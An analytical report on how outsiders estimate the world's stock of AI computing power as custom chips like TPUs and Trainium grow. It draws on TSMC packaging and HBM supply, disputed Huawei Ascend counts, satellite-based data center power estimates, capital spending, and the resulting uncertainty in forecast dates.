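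Memory sales measured in dollars can mislead when prices rise, because revenue can grow without more memory being sold. The memory needed for each chip is also growing. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the memory for a million H100s would supply only about 280,000 B300s. Those B300s would provide the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

TSMC's forecast of its AI revenue provides another check on estimates of growth in computing power. MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that TSMC expects revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, or about nine- to tenfold in total. Because TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and custom chips, a shift from one to the other would distort this figure less than it would distort an estimate based on Nvidia's sales. But computing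 power grows faster than TSMC's revenue when new chips do more arithmetic per dollar of manufacturing.

TSMC's annual report adds little, because it gives the revenue shares of the company's largest customers without naming them. Each share covers everything the customer buys, and TPUs ordered by Broadcom would count toward Broadcom's share. Taiwanese and South Korean export statistics have a similar weakness, because they classify exports by product type and destination and don't record who designed a chip. A jump in Korean memory exports to Taiwan might mean that more HBM was reaching TSMC's packaging lines, but it could also reflect higher prices or more shipments of ordinary memory.

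### Dividing the total among designers

Outsiders know how TSMC divides its capacity mainly from unofficial reports, which often indicate only whether a customer's share is rising or falling. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cites supply-chain sources who said that Amazon's Annapurna Labs had obtained more 3-nanometer capacity. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take CoWoS share from Nvidia in 2027, as AI agents increase demand for processors. If AMD uses some of that added share for general-purpose processors, CoWoS wafer counts will become a less reliable indicator of how many AI accelerators are made.

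The bank JP Morgan publishes estimates in wafers, which makes a comparison possible:

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's estimates agree best on Nvidia and AMD, which sell their chips and publish some of their sales results. JP Morgan's figures for Google are 37 percent higher than Epoch AI's for 2024 and 19 percent higher for 2025. They cover everything packaged for Broadcom, so Meta's chips may explain some of the gap. Global Semi Research estimated about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

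TrendForce estimates that Nvidia accounted for 68 percent of HBM by value in 2025 and Google for 9 percent, both within a percentage point of Epoch AI's estimates. The two differ most on AMD, which TrendForce puts at 10 percent and Epoch AI at 7. For Amazon, the figures are 8 and 6 percent. AMD's accounts are less helpful than Nvidia's because they combine AI GPUs with server processors.

### Can the shipment trackers settle it?

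Counterpoint, TrendForce, DIGITIMES, Omdia and several banks publish chip counts or forecasts by designer. These figures can be useful, as Morgan Stanley's early Trainium2 forecast was, but outsiders usually cannot see how they were calculated. Counterpoint says it compares the wafers used by foundries and packagers with data center spending and demand for AI applications, but its public summary does not include the calculation.

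In January 2026 Counterpoint forecast that custom chip shipments would pass 15 million in 2028 and exceed those of data center GPUs. In October DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecast 15.3 million custom chips for 2027, including 8.0 million from Google, compared with 9.1 million GPUs from Nvidia. Companies may have expanded their plans between the two forecasts, and Counterpoint and DIGITIMES may count different products.

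Both forecasts give Google about 52 percent of custom chips in 2027. The analysts follow the same supply chain and may have got the figure from the same people, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Agreement on Google's share also doesn't show the number of TPUs.

Estimates of even Nvidia's volumes vary. DIGITIMES's growth rate implies that Nvidia will ship about 7.7 million GPUs in 2026, while Fubon forecast 8.2 million and Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million. Epoch AI found a much larger gap between two estimates for Amazon in 2024. Omdia's total implied roughly a million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, while SemiAnalysis's chart suggested about 200,000.

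Some figures that look independent come from the same source. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* gives 5 million TPUs for 2027 and 7 million for 2028, citing supply-chain sources quoted by the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*. TrendForce's news service operates separately from its research team, though a reader could mistake the newspaper's figures for TrendForce's own forecast. Epoch AI's model uses capacity figures from TrendForce and DIGITIMES and market shares from Counterpoint, so if its estimates agree with one of those firms, that may be partly because it used the firm's data.

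### The dispute over Huawei

These methods are hard to apply to Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei does not publish their sales and China's supply chain is partly separate from TSMC's. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend output differ fourfold. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, while *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated 805,000. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast from the bank Mizuho. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes a Bloomberg report that covers only the 910C, Huawei's best chip that year.

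| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Possibly only chips made entirely in China |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | 910C only |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | Half 910B, half 910C |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | 910A, 910B and 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 653,000 of them 910C |

Patel and colleagues start from the parts Huawei could obtain. Before 2025, Huawei acquired more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. The Chinese foundry SMIC could make more dies.

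China had also obtained 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month before US controls took effect. That was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. A 910B uses four, so the chips SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025 would need about 5.8 million stacks, and the 507,000 it estimated for 2024 would need roughly 2 million more. Huawei therefore had enough parts to make 805,000 chips in 2025.

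That does not prove Huawei made them. But if Huawei made only 200,000 chips, it would have used 1.6 million HBM stacks that year even if all of them were 910Cs, leaving more than 9 million. Other Chinese companies could have used some of those, but it would still be odd for China to have had so many spare when Beijing was asking the United States to relax its controls on HBM. Patel and colleagues call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

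Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, the two figures measure different things and could both be right. Given the available parts, a total of 700,000 to 800,000 chips is more plausible, though Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 adds little support because it relies heavily on SemiAnalysis for the 910C.

The dispute matters more for estimates of China's computing power than for the world total. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2025 comes to about 530,000 H100e. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips, all 910Cs, the total would be about 150,000 H100e. The difference is about 2 percent of the world's stock of computing power at the end of 2025.

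Huawei's next generation of chips also showed that a production limit estimated from the supply of parts can be wrong. Patel and colleagues expected an HBM shortage to reduce Huawei's output in 2026, with enough Chinese-made memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI now estimates output of 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year. Half of them are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in larger quantities, so counting HBM stacks would miss them.

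### What happens if production leaves TSMC

TSMC's shortage gives designers a reason to seek other suppliers. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and cloud companies are seeking capacity from the packaging company Amkor and the foundry UMC, while other designers are considering Intel. Intel has its own packaging technology, EMIB, and Fubon's analysts already see the company as a possible maker of TPUs.

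If Intel packaged a fifth of the world's accelerators, an estimate based only on TSMC's CoWoS would be 20 percent too low. It could also understate the custom share if Google moved to Intel before Nvidia did. For example, if custom chips made up 20 percent of all packages, and Intel packaged a quarter of those custom chips while TSMC packaged everything else, the custom share in TSMC's data would be only 16 percent.

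Using outside packagers can also lead analysts to overcount chips. If Amkor completed packages that TSMC had started, an analyst who added the two companies' capacities together would count some chips twice. The capacity figures are useful only if the analyst knows which steps each company performs.

TSMC's wafer revenue would be a poor substitute for the missing packaging data. It would include any dies that TSMC made and Intel packaged, but AI chips use so few of TSMC's advanced wafers that even a large change in AI chip production could be mistaken for a change in phone or PC orders.

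Memory would remain the better limit, because chips made or packaged by Intel would still need HBM from the same three suppliers. Samsung would be harder to track than Intel because it both makes HBM and runs a foundry, so it could supply a chip's dies, memory and packaging itself. Some of that memory might then appear in its accounts as part of a finished chip rather than as a separate HBM sale.

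## What can spending, power use and satellite images show?

AI chips need buildings, electricity and cooling wherever they are made. The largest AI data centers are big enough for outsiders to estimate their power capacity from satellite images and permits. Working out how much computing power they hold is harder, because the images do not show which chips are inside. Large companies report their capital spending every quarter, which helps outsiders estimate how many Nvidia chips Microsoft and Meta buy. These figures are much less useful for Google and Amazon, which also install large numbers of their own chips.

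### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, then studies satellite images of them. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling units and fans, then use a model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove.

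IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most that the servers and networking equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Facility power also includes the electricity that the cooling uses. Epoch AI assumes facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

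Analysts have to recognize the type of cooling equipment as well as count the units. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Air quality permits offer another way to estimate a data center's power use. US data centers normally need one for their diesel backup generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, but at some of the largest AI data centers it is much lower. Utilities sometimes publish figures too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the Memphis utility gave the capacity of a substation at xAI's Colossus 1 as 150 megawatts. Images later showed another substation of about the same size,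 which fits the utility's plan to supply a further 150 megawatts.

For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources give facility power figures of 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Where Epoch AI had a reference value for IT power, its cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI had used those reference values to tune the model, so the comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

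Images are better at showing when a site was built. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced it had finished the steel structures at its Ajman site. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

Analysts find it harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, they looked for blurred fan blades, water vapor above the cooling towers and parked cars, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Without these signs, they often assume a building opens a certain number of months after its roof is finished.

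### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 79 megawatts of IT power. One building has seven cooling towers. Epoch AI's model gave them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. That is about 2.7 times the building's estimated IT power, so analysts presumably also had to judge how much of the cooling was spare.

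Estimators calculate the number of chips by dividing 79 megawatts by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. The table shows how many chips the same building could power for each of four chip types. The Trainium2 power figure comes from Epoch AI's estimates for an Amazon site.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
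| Nvidia H100 | 1,472 watts | 54,000 | 1 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,080 watts | 38,000 | 2.5 | 95,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,700 watts | 46,500 | 2.33 | 108,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 watts | 91,000 | 0.66 | 60,000 |

The building has 14 percent more computing power with TPU v7s than with B200s. Confusing a B200 with a Trainium2 would cause a much larger error, about 60 percent, and so would confusing one chip generation with another. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha's first building, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100e of computing power. It estimates 111,000 for the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, and about 400,000 for a fifth, expected in 2028.

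Actual sites also differ in how much computing power they get per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put xAI's second Memphis site at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100e. The Memphis site gets more computing power from less electricity because it uses B200s and B300s instead of Trainium2s.

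The power needed per chip is also less certain for custom chips. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, disclosed both its GPU count and its power capacity for 2023 and 2024. From these, Epoch AI calculated that an H100 or H200 needed 1,472 watts, close to the 1,454 watts given by its usual method, which starts from server specifications. There is no comparable test for the TPU. Epoch AI multiplies the v7's rated 960 watts by about 1.7, a ratio taken from Nvidia's GB200 servers. If the right ratio for Google's servers were 1.5, the Omaha building would hold 18 percent more TPUs than the table shows. Epoch AI reports in *Estimation* that it could not find a power rating for the TPU v5p.

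Epoch AI seems to have confused IT power with facility power when it checked its estimate for CoreWeave. The check assumed that 510,000 H100e at Abilene used 590 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's data center hub now lists 824 megawatts for 1.02 million H100e, which implies only about 410 megawatts for 510,000. The earlier figure is 1.4 times as high, the same ratio that Epoch AI uses to convert IT power into facility power. Using 590 megawatts, the check gave CoreWeave 734,000 H100e, close to the main estimate of 781,000, but using 410 megawatts raises the result to about 1.05 million. The check therefore no longer supports the main estimate, though that estimate may still be right, since many of CoreWeave's chips are older and less efficient than Abilene's.

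### How much the data center hub covers

Epoch AI publishes these estimates in an open database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database that November with 13 US sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. A recent version covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

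For most sites, Epoch AI expects the true computing power to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 100,000 H100e, that range is 67,000 to 150,000. For the record-setting sites, which it has researched more closely, the factor is 1.3. It expects opening dates to be right within three months for those sites and six months for the others. Errors at different sites partly cancel out in a total, but a wrong assumption about Google's chips could skew the estimates for every Google site in the same direction.

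Many of the missing chips are probably in data centers below 100 megawatts, which are easier to overlook and each matter less. The hub also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, even though their owners may have installed AI chips in them since. Amazon's standard buildings are a particular problem because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI had to rely on permits, construction dates and Amazon's chip count from October 2025.

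Outsiders may not know who owns or uses the chips in leased space. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list neither the chips' owner nor their user for DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site that now ranks fifth on the hub by power. Its 473 megawatts could support about 320,000 H100e if the chips were H100s, or 570,000 H100e if they were B200s.

Estimates are also uncertain when a company uses more than one kind of chip. Epoch AI generally assumes that Google's sites contain TPUs, although Google also buys Nvidia GPUs. This makes fairly little difference for new buildings, because Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's B200 provide similar amounts of computing power per megawatt. It would matter more at Amazon, because B200s provide much more computing power per megawatt than Amazon's Trainium2s.

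An estimate with the right chip and power capacity can still be wrong about how many racks are in use. For a planned building at the Huawei site, Epoch AI multiplies the reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the area. Some chips have also been delivered but not yet switched on. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 but was running 781,000.

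Electricity meters would show whether a site was operating, but outsiders rarely see the readings. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that researchers have to reconstruct power use from too little primary data. Even with a meter reading, an estimator would have to allow for idle time and maintenance, because AI data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity. A site that averaged 70 megawatts could have a capacity of 88 to 117 megawatts.

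National totals for data center power use are too uncertain to help much in estimating AI computing power. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study's upper estimate of US data center power use in 2025 was about 50 percent above its lower one. Those totals also include data centers that do no AI work.

### What capital spending reveals

Capital spending is money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Large US companies report it every quarter, and auditors check the annual accounts. The five largest hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, so their spending covers most of the market. But they do not report how much of this spending goes to AI, or how much goes to chips rather than buildings.

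The figures are most useful for Microsoft and Meta, whose own chip programs are still small. Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's total data center revenue by each company's estimated share of it, then compares the result with the company's total capital spending. The table shows this comparison for 2025, using Nvidia's data center revenue of about $194 billion for the year to January 2026.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Assumed share of Nvidia's revenue | Implied spending on Nvidia | Nvidia's share of capital spending |
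|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $110 billion | 21% | $41 billion | 37% |
| Meta | $72 billion | 11% | $21 billion | 30% |
| Meta | $72 billion | 13% | $25 billion | 35% |

The two rows for Meta show why Epoch AI raised the company's share from the analysts' 11 percent. At 11 percent, Nvidia would have received a smaller fraction of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than the year before, even though AI was presumably driving the rapid growth in that spending.

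Epoch AI also worked in the other direction, using total capital spending to estimate how much went to Nvidia. This put Microsoft at about 18 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue and Meta at 11 percent, each roughly 15 percent below the share Epoch AI adopted. Capital spending therefore limits both companies' shares to a fairly narrow range, though Epoch AI describes this model as only a sketch.

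The same approach barely narrows the range for Google. Epoch AI puts Google's share of Nvidia's revenue between 5 and 15 percent, which would mean Google spent $10 billion to $29 billion with Nvidia. Either amount fits easily within Google's capital spending of about $90 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs and the data centers around them together cost several times the roughly $12 billion Google paid for the chips. That total is probably much more than the $18 billion by which Google's capital spending exceeded Meta's, so Google probably bought less from Nvidia than Meta did.

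Amazon spends more than any of the others, but a large minority of its capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. If that share is somewhere between 25 and 40 percent, Amazon's 2025 spending on everything else is uncertain by about $19 billion. That is more than the roughly $17 billion that Epoch AI's estimates imply it spent on Nvidia equipment.

Custom chips also change how much computing power a dollar of capital spending buys. At the prices and power needs given earlier, a gigawatt of B200s costs about $18 billion and a gigawatt of TPU v7s about $7 billion. Epoch AI uses a total of $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever chips a data center contains. If that figure is right for B200s, and everything except the chips costs the same per gigawatt for TPUs, $10 billion of capital spending would buy about 320,000 H100e of B200s or 500,000 H100e of TPU v7s. An estimator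 who did not know how Google divided its spending between the two chips could therefore be wrong by more than half.

Oracle's capital spending is misleading in a different way because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital budget on computing equipment. It spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta in 2025. Comparing capital spending alone would put Oracle's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 6 percent, but Epoch AI uses 7 to 8 percent.

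Abilene provides a rough check on that estimate. Epoch AI thinks Oracle had installed about 250,000 H100e there by September 2025, around half of what it estimates Oracle bought from Nvidia in the first nine months of that year. That fraction is plausible for Oracle's largest project, but the check would not reveal a moderate error in Oracle's share.

More of the spending on AI chips may move from the hyperscalers' accounts to those of neoclouds. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If they respond by renting more capacity from neoclouds, the neoclouds will report the spending on the chips that provide it.

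### How independent the evidence is

Epoch AI can estimate a site's electrical power without data on chip sales, but it usually needs such data to estimate computing power. When it does not know which chips a building contains, it looks up what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, using data that come mostly from its own estimates of chip sales. If those estimates had the wrong mix of TPU versions, Epoch AI could repeat the mistake in its data center estimates, and the two sets of estimates could appear to confirm each other.

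Epoch AI also started from data center figures when it estimated xAI's chips and when it overestimated Trainium2. It says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of its ownership data. However, the 46 percent coverage figure uses Epoch AI's estimate of total chip sales as its denominator. The hub can set a minimum for operating computing power, but it cannot give a world total on its own.

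The hub was a weak check on Google's total at the end of 2025. The Google sites in the June 2026 data had about 0.9 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's sales estimates suggest Google had received about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs by the end of September 2025. The rest were presumably in older, smaller or unidentified sites, or not yet running. With two-thirds of the total missing, an error as large as the one behind Epoch AI's 36 percent revision of TPU computing power would have been hard to spot.

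Capital spending figures come from the buyers' accounts, so they can be used to check Nvidia's. The Hyperscale revenue in Nvidia's first table for the year to January 2026 was about a quarter of the five companies' total capital spending. That is plausible, but the check is weak because a 10 percent overstatement of that revenue would equal only 2 to 3 percent of the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI also used Meta's capital spending to set Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue, so that spending can't confirm the share.

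Data center evidence should become more valuable as sales data get worse, because TPUs bought through MediaTek would need power and cooling just like those from Broadcom, and so would chips packaged by Intel. The hub can also track TPUs at companies other than Google. Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt of TPU capacity Anthropic is due to receive in 2026 equals about 600,000 v7s, or 1.4 million H100e. If Anthropic's data centers were visible, outsiders could check whether that capacity had been built, even if they couldn't see Broadcom's accounts.

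Estimators would still need to know which chips each site used. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months (about 2.3 times a year), while the record for computing power has doubled every seven (about 3.3 times a year). Computing power has grown faster mostly because newer chips do more work per watt, an improvement that an estimator who tracked only power use would miss.

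## How much accuracy do forecasters lose as the custom share grows?

Forecasters lose fairly little accuracy in estimating the world total. Custom chips made up a quarter of the stock at the end of 2025. At that share, a good estimate of the total should be within a factor of about 1.2 of the true figure nine times out of ten. If the share grew to three-quarters, that factor would rise to about 1.4. Estimates for a single company, quarter or chip model can be much less certain.

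### The error in the world total

An estimate of the total adds an estimate of merchant chips to an estimate of custom chips, and each has its own error. The standard formula for combining the two errors is:

relative variance = (1 − s)²σN² + s²σC² + 2ρs(1 − s)σNσC

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Relative variance | The square of the total's typical error, as a fraction of the total |
| s | Custom chips' share of the total |
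| σN | Typical error in the Nvidia estimate, as a fraction of that estimate |
| σC | Typical error in the custom estimate, as a fraction of that estimate |
| ρ | How closely the two errors move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always in the same direction) |

To use a 90 percent range of k times either way, divide the natural logarithm of k by 1.645. A range of 1.2 times for Nvidia gives a σN of 0.111, and a range of 1.5 times for custom chips gives a σC of 0.246. If custom chips are 25 percent of the total and the errors are unrelated, the total's typical error is:

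√((0.75 × 0.111)² + (0.25 × 0.246)²) = 0.104

That converts back to a factor of 1.19 in either direction, or 17 million to 24 million for a stock of about 20 million H100e. This calculation is the reference's, not Epoch AI's, and for simplicity it groups AMD's and Huawei's chips with Nvidia's.

The range for Nvidia is close to the ranges Epoch AI published for recent GPUs, which were mostly a factor of 1.17 to 1.22 in either direction for one model in one quarter. The range for custom chips is harder to choose. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3.07 million to 4.55 million, or only a factor of 1.22 in either direction. The table shows the total's range with both values.

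| Custom share | Custom range 1.22, errors unrelated | Custom range 1.5, errors unrelated | Custom range 1.5, errors fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 75% | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.42 |

If outsiders really know the custom total to within a factor of 1.22, forecasters lose almost no accuracy as the custom share grows. Their estimate of overall computing power is even slightly more accurate at a 50 percent custom share, because unrelated errors in two estimates of similar size partly cancel out. If outsiders know the custom total only to within a factor of 1.5, accuracy falls gradually as the share grows.

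Errors in the GPU and TPU counts are probably somewhat related. For example, if memory costs more than estimators think, GPUs and TPUs probably both cost more than they assume, and both counts will be too high. But an estimator who starts from TSMC's total packaging capacity would make errors in opposite directions, since any wafer wrongly assigned to Google would be missing from Nvidia's count. Epoch AI notes that one could argue for a link in either direction between its errors on Google's GPUs and on Google's TPUs, and treats them as unrelated.

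Google's fleet is also a useful check on the formula, because TPUs already make up three-quarters of that fleet. Epoch AI simulated the combined fleet and estimated it at 4.98 million H100e, with an uncertainty factor of 1.17 in either direction. The formula gives nearly the same uncertainty, a factor of 1.18.

### Are the published ranges wide enough?

The table compares four of Epoch AI's estimates with the chip designer's own count or, for TPUs, with Epoch AI's revised estimate. The last column shows the closest range Epoch AI has published.

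| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | Comparison figure | Error | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4.0 million (Nvidia) | 1.08 times too high | About 1.2 |
| Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3.0 million (Nvidia) | 1.18 times too low | About 1.2 |
| TPU computing power | 2.3 million H100e | 3.1 million H100e (revised estimate) | 1.36 times too low | 1.22 |
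| Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million | 1.4 million (Amazon) | 1.8 times too high | None |

Both Nvidia errors fall within the range, though the Blackwell error barely does. These were easier tests, because Nvidia had released its counts before Epoch AI made the estimates. The TPU revision falls outside the range. If 1.22 had been the right range, an error as large as 1.36 would have occurred only about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch AI published the 1.22 range after the revision and may have better information now. But Google has never released a count that could confirm the new figure.

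The Trainium2 estimate is more worrying. In January 2026 Epoch AI gave no interval for it, but said it was "relatively confident" the total was over 2 million. Epoch AI has since published a model with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. That range includes Amazon's figure, but Epoch AI knew the figure when it published the model.

Four comparisons are too few to determine the right range, but 1.5 seems more sensible than 1.22 for custom chips as a whole. Even 1.5 may be too narrow for a single program with as little evidence as Trainium had.

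Nvidia's figures have also helped Epoch AI check its price assumptions. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its code had been using higher Nvidia prices than intended. The corrected code estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and its estimated total ended up almost the same as before the correction. If the same thing had happened with TPUs, Epoch AI would have had no official count to show that the corrected estimate was too high.

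Some errors are unrelated to the type of chip and are not reflected in any uncertainty range. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its ownership data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The error had added about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent, to the world total, almost as much as all of Amazon's own chips.

### One company, one quarter, one chip

The two custom-chip corrections show that a total can change less than its parts. The TPU revision added about 0.8 million H100e, raising Google's TPU figure by 36 percent. The Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million, lowering Amazon's Trainium2 figure by 44 percent. The sum of the two figures changed by only 2 percent.

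That was partly luck. If both corrections had been upward, the custom total would have risen by about 40 percent and the world total by about 9 percent.

Errors cancel more dependably in estimates based on Broadcom's accounts. If an estimator assigns $1 billion too much of Broadcom's revenue to Google and $1 billion too little to OpenAI, both companies' figures are wrong, but the total changes only if the two companies' chips provide different amounts of computing power per dollar.

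Estimates for individual chip models don't have this protection. The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 figures for single quarters of 2025. The range is the square root of the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom.

| Chip and quarter | Estimate | 90% interval | Range either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, April–June (first quarter) | 215,000 | 183,000–254,000 | 1.18 |
| TPU v6e, July–September | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.28 |
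| TPU v7, July–September (first quarter) | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 1.8 |
| TPU v5p, April–June (last quarter) | 32,000 | 8,700–53,000 | 2.5 |

The B300 and the TPU v7 were both new, but Nvidia had told investors roughly how much of its revenue came from the B300. For the TPU, estimators had to guess how quickly production had switched to the v7. This uncertainty recurs with every new TPU, so estimates of what Google received last quarter will usually be less certain than estimates of what it has received in total.

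Comparisons between companies can also become less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is clear which has more Nvidia chips. If Epoch AI has set Nvidia's prices too high, its counts for Microsoft and Meta are both too low, but the ratio between them is still right. The same error does not affect the TPU count in the same way. Epoch AI's figures give Google's TPUs about twice the computing power of Meta's Nvidia GPUs. If the errors in the TPU and Nvidia counts are unrelated, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8.

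### What the error does to a forecast date

Many forecasts say when the world, or a company, will have a certain amount of computing power. An error in the current stock moves that date by:

doubling time × log₂(error factor)

The effect is fairly small because the stock grows so fast. If the stock doubles every seven months, an estimate of half the true figure makes the forecast only seven months late. The table also shows the effect for a nine-month doubling time, which Epoch AI's newer trend implies.

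| Error in the stock | Custom share | Shift if the stock doubles every 7 months | Shift if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 25%, errors unrelated | 1.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.25 | 50%, errors unrelated | 2.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.36 | 75%, errors unrelated | 3.1 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.42 | 75%, errors fully linked | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |

If the errors are unrelated, increasing the custom share from 25 to 75 percent therefore adds less than two months of uncertainty in either direction. The growth rate matters more. Starting from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the stock would reach 100 million around May 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or around September 2027 if it doubled every nine.

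AI 2027 forecast a stock of 100 million H100e by December 2027, which implied growth of 2.25 times a year and a stock of about 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data suggest slightly over 20 million, which would put the world about a month and a half ahead of the forecast. But the estimate's range of 17 million to 24 million includes 18 million, so the data cannot show whether the world was ahead.

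A consistent error in the custom estimate would have little effect on measured growth. Suppose estimators always missed a third of custom computing power while custom chips' true share rose from 25 to 50 percent over two years. If total computing power actually grew 2.5 times a year, they would measure growth of about 2.4 times. Sudden corrections cause more trouble, because a forecaster who compares an old estimate with a revised one could mistake the correction for growth.

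Forecasters also need to decide whether to count delivered or operating chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that chips take one quarter to install. Confusing the two numbers would cause an error of a factor of 1.25, as large as the whole range for a world where half the computing power is custom.

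### Are custom chips easier to trace to an owner?

Custom chips arguably make ownership clearer, even if they make the total less certain. Until 2026 Google owned essentially all TPUs, and Amazon still owns all Trainium chips, so anyone who knew how many of these chips existed also knew who owned them.

Nvidia's chips pass through many more companies. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent* explains that a widely repeated claim that four customers provided 46 percent of Nvidia's revenue referred to direct customers, which are mostly server makers. To estimate how many GPUs Google owns, outsiders need both Nvidia's total and Google's share of it, and their figure for Google's share is little more than an informed guess.

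Epoch AI attributes about 60 percent of Nvidia's computing power to the five hyperscalers and smaller amounts to xAI and CoreWeave. Roughly a quarter, or about 3.4 million H100e, is spread among other buyers, including dozens of neoclouds, with no full breakdown by owner. That is nearly as much computing power as all of Google's TPUs provide.

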